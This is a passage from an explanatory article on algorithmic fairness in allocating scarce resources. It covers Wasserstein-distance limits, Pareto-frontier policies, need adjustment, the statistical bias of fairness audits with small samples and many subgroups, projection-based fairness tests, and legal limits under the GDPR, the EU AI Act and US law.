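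| Rule | Hours in A | Hours in B | Total | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 20 | 2 |
| δ = 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Smallest distance with ε = 10% | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 18 | 1 |
| Smallest distance with A's average at least 5.5 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 4 and 4 | 19 | 1.5 |
| No shortfall for B relative to A | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Fairest allocation on the Pareto frontier | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 20 | 2 |

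Viviano and Bradic show with a simple model why the order matters. Suppose a training course raises the chance of finding work by 60 percentage points for members of A and 20 for members of B, and the groups are equal in size. Training nobody gives a gap of zero. If there are places for half the population, training 25% of A and 75% of B is better, because it raises each group's average chance by 15 points. But if there are places for 90% of the population, equal gains are possible only if some places stay empty. For example, everyone in B and a third of A could be trained, which is only two-thirds of the population. The frontier method fills every place, which leaves a gap of 28 points.

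They also tested the method on data from 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for North American students, 26% of them women. At most 150 could take part, and the outcome was whether a student later worked in the start-up. In one version of the analysis, the rule with the highest estimated total gave women a 37.6% chance and men a 27.2% chance. A rule meant to be fairer, which could not use gender and had to benefit women on average at least as much as men, left both groups worse off, with chances of 33.1% for women and 26.5% for men.

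The Pareto frontier doesn't limit the loss in total benefit. When Viviano and Bradic chose the policy on the frontier with the smallest absolute gap in selection rates, women's chance rose to 43.3% and men's fell to 20.8%. The overall chance, weighted by group size, fell from about 30% to 27%. A decision-maker who wants to limit such losses still needs an efficiency allowance. Viviano and Bradic also consider a signed gap, which keeps falling as the disadvantaged group moves ahead, so choosing between a signed and an absolute gap means deciding whether to favour that group.

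The frontier compares group averages, so it doesn't protect individuals either.

### Cleaner power plants under a budget

*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) applied the frontier method to air pollution from American coal-fired power plants. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust, can reduce deaths in many places downwind. The planner chooses which plants to equip but can't control who breathes the cleaner air.

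The study covers 459 plants and 35,036 ZIP codes. It uses a model of how wind carries pollution, along with 2005 death rates from the records of 2,213,471 people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. The high-poverty group is the quarter of ZIP codes with the largest share of Medicare members who also qualify for Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Equipping every plant would cost about $48.8 billion, and Kim and colleagues express budgets as percentages of that amount.

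The study measures disparity as the absolute difference between the two groups' average benefits, where benefit is the estimated reduction in mortality. This isn't a Wasserstein distance, so the budgets in the study don't show what budget a Wasserstein limit would require.

About 99% of scrubbers would reduce deaths, but the low-poverty group gains more from them. The fair policy narrowed the gap partly by passing over plants in the Southeast and central United States that an efficient policy would equip first. The low-poverty group benefited less than it would have under the policy with the largest total benefit. Kim and colleagues describe this loss but don't give a single figure for it, though they show how much more money is needed to avoid it.

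They required the low-poverty group to benefit at least as much as it would under the most beneficial policy at a given budget, and then minimised the disparity:

| Budget that sets the low-poverty group's guarantee | Budget needed for a fair policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (about $9.8 billion) | at least 30% (about $14.6 billion) | $4.9 billion |
| 50% (about $24.4 billion) | at least 60% (about $29.3 billion) | $4.9 billion |

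The extra cost is approximate because budgets were tested mostly in steps of 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a floor for the better-off group also left a larger disparity than the fair policy without the guarantee, especially at the higher level. The floor therefore doesn't remove the conflict between the groups, since it adds to the budget and widens the gap.

### Equal hours and unequal needs

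The second premise fails most obviously when groups differ in how much they need. Suppose people with a mild illness need 2 hours of care and people with a severe illness need 8. Group A has three mild cases and one severe case, while group B has one mild case and three severe ones. If the council meets every need, A's members receive 2, 2, 2 and 8 hours and B's receive 2, 8, 8 and 8. W1 is then 3 hours, although everyone has the care they need. To meet a strict limit on W1, the council would have to cut care for B's severe cases or give A's mild cases care they don't need.

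One solution is to compare unmet need, which is the hours a person needs minus the hours they receive. Another is to compare the groups only within each level of need:

Wq(F_a,z, F_b,z) ≤ δ for every pair of groups a and b and every level of need z

Here F_a,z is the distribution of hours among members of group a whose need is z. Both methods give a distance of zero when the council meets every need, but they can disagree when it can't. Suppose it has only 20 of the 40 hours required:

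| Plan | Hours in A (mild, mild, mild, severe) | Hours in B (mild, severe, severe, severe) | W1 in unmet need | W1 among severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each person's need | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 4, 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Same unmet need in both groups | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 6, 6 | 0 | 1.33 |

The first plan treats people with the same illness alike, but leaves B with more unmet need because B is sicker. The second equalises the groups' unmet need by giving nothing to mild cases and favouring two of B's severe cases over A's. The first plan leaves everyone with 50% of their need unmet, so it would be the fairer one if unmet need were measured as a share of each person's need.

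Comparing within levels of need suits a service that should treat similar patients alike and isn't responsible for how many people fall ill. It is less suitable if past injustice made one group sicker, for example because the city built its most polluting factories nearby. Comparing within levels of need treats the extra illness as given, while total unmet need shows the burden it creates. Equalising unmet need still requires a safeguard against levelling down, because a council can do it by withholding care from the group that has enough. Parfit similarly argues that if distribution according to need aimed only to give everyone an equally worthwhile life, levelling down would achieve this just as well. He therefore interprets the principle as a form of priority for the worse off.

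When each person either receives a good or doesn't, a rule called equal opportunity requires that, among people who have a condition, the same share receive the good in each group. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* shows that this rule can be very inefficient when resources are scarce and the decision-maker knows less about one group.

Suppose A and B each have 1,000 members, of whom 100 have a disease, and a clinic has 100 appointments. Records identify A's sick members exactly but provide no information about B's. The clinic could treat 100 sick people by giving every appointment to A's sick members. Equal opportunity would require giving about 91 appointments to randomly chosen members of B, and the clinic would treat only about 18 sick people. The paper proposes counting only the sick people that the clinic could reach if it gave a group all its appointments, which is 100 in A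 and 10 in B on average. Treating the same share of these in each group requires 50 appointments per group and reaches about 55 sick people. This limits the loss, but it also gives B a smaller claim to appointments because the clinic knows less about B's members.

Need may be recorded wrongly. Baumann describes a widely used American algorithm that was meant to find patients with high health needs but used their past healthcare costs as a proxy. As a result, fewer Black patients received the support they needed. Cost is a poor proxy for need if one group has had less access to care, because its members can be just as ill but have lower costs.

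A need-adjusted limit can hide this kind of error. Suppose everyone in both groups needs 8 hours, but the recorded need in B is only 6, and the council provides exactly the recorded hours. Recorded unmet need is zero in both groups, so the distance is zero. Comparing people with the same recorded need also shows no gap, because nobody in B has a recorded need of 8. The unadjusted distance in hours is 2, which is also the true difference in unmet need. A council that adjusts for need should therefore also examine the unadjusted distance and check any large difference against evidence of need that doesn't depend on past use of the service, such as a fresh clinical assessment.

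## Checking the limit with limited data and changing populations

A council with an accurate record for everyone it serves can calculate the distance between its groups' outcomes exactly. An auditor who sees only a sample has to estimate that distance, and the upward bias mentioned earlier can be large.

Suppose outcomes in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true distance is zero, and the auditor draws one person from each group. The measured W1 is the gap between two random numbers, or the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. A threshold t separates them with probability 2t(1 − t), because one number must fall below t and the other above it. The average measured distance is therefore:

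∫₀¹ 2t(1 − t) dt = 1/3

With n people from each group, the two sample shares at a given threshold typically differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. W1 adds up these differences over all thresholds, so its error shrinks at the same rate. In this example the average is close to 0.44/√n. If outcomes run from 0 to 10 hours of care instead, the averages are:

| People sampled from each group | Average measured W1 when the true distance is 0 |
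|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 hours |
| 10 | 1.35 hours |
| 100 | 0.44 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.14 hours |

Halving the error takes four times as many people. Sampling more of the larger group barely helps, because the error is roughly proportional to √(1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m people. Sampling ten people from one group and 10,000 from the other still gives an average error of about 1 hour. If δ is half an hour, a small group would usually fail the check even if the council treated it the same as everyone else.

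Estimation error can be larger for higher-order Wasserstein distances. For a yes-or-no outcome, W2 is the square root of the difference in acceptance rates, so its error shrinks only in proportion to one over the fourth root of the sample size. If half of each group receives the good, the true distance is zero, but samples of 100 people per group give an average W1 of about 0.06 and an average W2 of about 0.22. With samples of 10,000 per group, the averages fall to about 0.006 for W1 and 0.07 for W2.

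The bias fades when the true gap is large. If everyone in one group is worse off than everyone in the other, the measured W1 equals the difference between the sample averages, which is unbiased.

*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns that overestimates of disparity can prompt developers to adjust a model needlessly and make it less accurate for everybody. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the original one to gauge uncertainty, doesn't fix the overestimation. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that it adds a second round of sampling error, so the resulting intervals miss the true disparity far more often than they should.

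As a simple benchmark, the auditor can use a permutation test, shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the distance each time to see what chance alone would produce. In the home care example, there are 70 ways to divide the eight people into two labelled groups of four. All of them give a W1 of at least 1.5 hours, the value for the actual groups. If the eight people were a random sample from two large populations, their W1 would therefore be no evidence that the populations differ. But if they are the council's only clients, 1.5 hours is the actual distance between the groups.

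An allocator can pass such a test even when the distance exceeds δ, because small samples often fail to reveal even large gaps. A rule that faults the allocator only for statistically significant gaps therefore gives small groups the least protection. An auditor should report the range of distances compatible with the data, and the regulator should decide in advance who bears the burden of proof when δ lies within that range.

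### Groups defined by several attributes

Combining attributes makes groups smaller and more numerous. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) counted the subgroups in Californian census data. Their subgroups can leave some attributes open, so women over 60 of any race form a subgroup. An attribute with k values therefore has k + 1 options, and the number of subgroups is the product of these option counts across all attributes, minus one to exclude the whole population.

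| Dataset | People | Attributes | Possible subgroups | Average members per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 | about 2,400 |
| Public health coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 | about 10 |

The last column follows from the others. With 12 attributes, each person belongs to 4,095 subgroups, one for each combination of one or more attributes. Even two attributes can be too many for a small dataset. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* notes that many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

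A limit on the largest distance between any two groups makes the bias worse, because the largest distance comes from the pair whose samples happen to differ most. In the earlier example with 32 subgroups, suppose hours are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in every subgroup, so the true distances are all zero, and an auditor samples 10 people from each. The gap between the highest and lowest sample averages will typically exceed 3.5 hours, and the largest W1 between samples is at least as large as that gap.

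Leaving out small groups would reduce the noise but could hide the people most at risk. Němeček and colleagues use a measure that gives small groups less weight instead. For a yes-or-no decision, it is:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |overall selection rate − subgroup's selection rate|

This is much easier to estimate, but it gives small groups little protection. If the overall selection rate is 50%, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and is never selected scores only 0.005. That would pass a threshold of 0.01, which the researchers used in most of their experiments with a false-positive version of this measure.

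Their method for handling millions of subgroups is more widely useful. A solver trains a model, finds the subgroup with the largest violation, adds a constraint for it and solves the problem again. In the experiments, it never needed constraints for more than 47 subgroups. On new data, violations slightly exceeded the threshold but were mostly less than 1.5 times the threshold. An allocator could add Wasserstein limits in the same way, although each one would usually be nonconvex.

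### The smallest change that would make a policy fair

A Wasserstein projection test measures how much the data would have to change for an existing policy to count as fair. Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, developed it for models that predict a yes-or-no result. It works as follows:

1. The auditor keeps the policy fixed and chooses a fairness criterion.
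2. The auditor finds the smallest change to people's recorded characteristics under which the policy would meet the criterion. The size of the change is the W2 distance between the original data and the changed data. Group labels and recorded results must stay the same.
3. The auditor multiplies the squared distance by the sample size. If the result is larger than sampling error would normally produce, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the policy is fair.

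The distance here is between two versions of a dataset, not between two groups' outcomes.

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, extend the test to numerical predictions. Their criterion is equality of averages, which they consider easier to interpret than equality of distributions. Suppose a score rises by β points for each unit of a single characteristic, and the groups' average scores are μ_A and μ_B. Their formula for the smallest squared change then simplifies to:

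T = p_A p_B (μ_A − μ_B)² / β²

Suppose the groups are the same size, their average scores differ by 1 point, and β = 2. The smallest change that closes the gap moves everyone's characteristic by a quarter of a unit, up in the lower-scoring group and down in the other, so T = 0.25² = 0.0625. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the threshold at the 5% level is 3.84. With 100 people, the test statistic is 100 × 0.0625 = 6.25, so the auditor rejects the hypothesis of fairness. With 40 people and the same gap, the statistic is 2.5, so the auditor does not reject it.

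For a linear score, this test gives the same result as the ordinary large-sample test for a difference between two averages, because β cancels out. The projection also describes the change needed. Because the test compares averages, it can't detect a difference in spread.

Taskesen and colleagues applied their original test to data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The dataset covers 6,172 people, and the researchers used the part on violent reoffending. They trained their own models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The criterion required that, among people who did reoffend, the average predicted probability be the same for African-American and Caucasian defendants.

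They trained models with 50 levels of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small. At the 5% level, the test rejected fairness over a wide range of penalties. Only models with a strong penalty passed, and these were less accurate. A very strong penalty pushes everyone's prediction towards the same value, which closes the gap between groups by making the model less informative.

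The test is also conservative in small samples. In 2,000 simulated trials with a fair model and a 5% significance level, it wrongly rejected fairness in 0.7% of trials with 100 people and 4.25% with 500. With 100 people, such a low false alarm rate can mean that the test misses real unfairness.

### Adding a utility requirement

A policy that treats everyone equally badly can pass a fairness test. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, therefore add a minimum level of utility. The auditor looks for the smallest change to the data under which both conditions hold:

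W1 between the groups' chances of treatment ≤ δ

average utility ≥ U

A person's expected utility is their chance of treatment times their utility with treatment, plus their chance of no treatment times their utility without it. A lender could set U to a minimum expected repayment, and a hospital could set it to a minimum improvement in health. The two utilities have to be estimated, since nobody both receives and goes without the same treatment. The estimates are reliable only if the recorded characteristics account for every factor that affects both who gets treated and their results.

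In a simulated pricing problem with older and younger buyers, the test statistic rose as the researchers raised U. When they relaxed the fairness limit, the test allowed a larger difference in how the policy treated the two age groups. An auditor can't tell from a rejection which condition failed, so they should also report the measured distance and utility separately.

The fairness condition compares the chances that the same mix of people would have if the policy treated them all as members of one group with the chances they would have if it treated them all as members of the other. Unlike a limit on actual outcomes, it does not count a gap that arises because the groups have different characteristics.

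The calculation also replaces W1 with the average difference between each person's two chances, which can be larger. Suppose x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the policy gives a person a chance of x as a member of A and 1 − x as a member of B. The two distributions of chances are identical, so W1 is zero, but the average difference is 0.5. The test can therefore be stricter than its stated criterion. The two measures are equal in the pricing simulation, where being young never lowers the chance of treatment.

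### Audits for populations that may change

Even an exact measurement describes only the population at the time. The worst-case audit in *From Fragile to Certified*, mentioned earlier, allows for change. Let P be the observed population, Q a possible future one and ρ the audit's radius, which limits how far people's characteristics may shift. For a yes-or-no decision, the audit requires:

gap in selection rates under Q ≤ δ, for every Q with Wq(P, Q) ≤ ρ

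The audit assumes that group labels and true results don't change, so it doesn't cover a change in the groups' sizes.

The worst case is easiest to see for W∞, under which each person's characteristics can move by at most ρ. Suppose a policy selects 40% of group A and 36% of group B, and that moves of this size could add another 3% of A to those selected and remove 2% of B. In the worst case, A's selection rate rises to 43% and B's falls to 34%, so the gap grows from 4 to 9 percentage points.

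For finite orders, ρ limits the average movement, so the worst case changes the decisions that affect the gap most per unit of movement. This makes small groups especially vulnerable. Suppose there are 90 people in A and 10 in B, and several people in each group are 1 point away from the cut-off. A W1 radius of 0.02 allows 2 points of movement in total, enough to change two decisions. Those two changes would shift the selection rate by 2.2 percentage points in A or 20 in B.

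*From Fragile to Certified* first tested how much ordinary measurements vary. The researchers drew samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets, 10,000 times for each test. The measured gaps varied widely on several datasets, even when the model stayed the same.

The main experiment used applications for home equity credit. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers drew 1,000 people, trained a classifier and calculated the worst-case gap for a W2 radius of 0.01. This gap was usually at least as large as the gap in the full dataset, as a safe estimate should be. But the samples came from that same dataset, so the experiment tests protection against sampling error more than against a real change in the population, such as one caused by a recession. To account for sampling error formally, the method enlarges the radius by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the sample size.

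A simpler safeguard for numerical outcomes is to aim below the limit δ. If each group's outcome distribution can move by at most ρ, the distance between two groups can grow by at most 2ρ, so an allocator can aim for δ − 2ρ. With a limit of 1 hour and possible shifts of 0.1 hours, the target would be 0.8 hours. Using the same ρ for both groups may underestimate the shift in a small group, whose average can change quickly when a few people join or leave.

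### When outcomes are predictions

An allocator often has to apply the limit to predicted benefits, and a model may predict them less well for one group. Suppose everyone in A gains 5 units from a programme, while half of B gain 2 and half gain 8. If the model has no data that distinguishes B's members from each other, it predicts B's average of 5 for all of them. The distance between the predicted distributions is then zero, but the true W1 is 3.

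The possible distortion has a simple bound. Pairing each person's prediction with their true outcome shows that a group's predicted and true distributions are no further apart than its average absolute error. Therefore:

true W1 ≤ predicted W1 + average error in A + average error in B

If the average errors are 0.3 hours in A and 0.9 in B, the true distance could be as large as 1.7 hours when the predicted distance is 0.5. The same bound holds for W2 with root-mean-square errors. Better predictions for the disadvantaged group therefore make a limit on the predicted distance constrain the true distance more tightly, even if the allocation rule doesn't change.

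Wang and Chen studied how to train models to make such predictions, using data on 48,784 patients, 11.4% of them Black. Their model predicted each patient's benefit from care, a measure they had constructed from chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs. They then allocated care within a budget using alpha fairness, not a Wasserstein limit.

They compared models by prediction error, the gap in error between the groups, and regret, which is the loss in the allocation's fairness score from using predictions instead of true benefits. For their largest neural network, the results were:

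| Training objective | Average squared error | Gap in squared error between groups | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 118.9 | 42.4 | 0.139 |
| Regret only | 270.3 | 142.0 | 0.129 |
| Regret and the gap in error | 144.5 | 54.4 | 0.129 |

Training on regret alone produced slightly better allocations but much less accurate predictions, with a larger gap between the groups. Adding a penalty on that gap removed most of it without increasing regret. An allocation can therefore score well even when the predictions for one group are poor. Those errors could matter more for a Wasserstein limit because it depends on the predicted distributions. Once people have received care, the allocator should repeat the check with their actual outcomes.

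### Missing group labels

All these checks require knowing who belongs to which group. When records lack this information, analysts often estimate each person's probability of membership from details such as their address, then weight outcomes by that probability. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that the resulting estimates are biased when the probabilities are not perfectly accurate.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same population. The first is 80% group A and 20% group B, and the second is the reverse. Everyone in A receives 6 hours of care and everyone in B receives 4, so W1 is 2. An analyst who knows only where people live gives each resident of the first neighbourhood a weight of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and reverses the weights for the second. The estimated averages are then 5.36 and 4.64 hours, and the estimated W1 is 0.72. The estimate is too low even though the neighbourhood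 shares are correct, because the weights don't distinguish between members of A and B who live in the same neighbourhood.

If the gap were entirely between neighbourhoods, the estimate would be right. The analyst can't tell these cases apart without some true labels, for example from a voluntary survey. *De-Biasing the Bias* shows how to calculate a plausible range for the bias, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

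### Legal limits on using group membership

The law may treat measuring a gap between groups differently from using group membership to allocate resources. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. This restriction doesn't cover age, sex or place of residence, although discrimination laws may.

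The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Němeček and colleagues point out that Article 10 calls for measures against "possible biases" but doesn't define bias, so developers choose between averages and Wasserstein distances. The Act also allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, when strictly necessary and with safeguards. This doesn't by itself allow an agency to give people different amounts because of their race.

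In the United States, the answer depends on what is being allocated and who allocates it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. Government bodies that classify people by race must satisfy the strictest form of constitutional review, while the standards for sex and age are less demanding. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy affects groups unequally. The order didn't repeal the underlying statutes.

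These restrictions can rule out moving each group's outcomes towards a common distribution, which requires knowing a person's group at the time of the decision. *From Fragile to Certified* instead studies models that don't use the sensitive attribute, citing the GDPR and Title VII, and uses group labels only to audit them. An allocator can similarly compare several group-blind rules by measuring the distance each one produces. This may leave a wider gap or lose more efficiency. In the United States, choosing a neutral rule because of its racial effects can also be challenged legally. Limits between urban and rural areas, as in the Georgia vaccine study, usually raise fewer of these difficulties.
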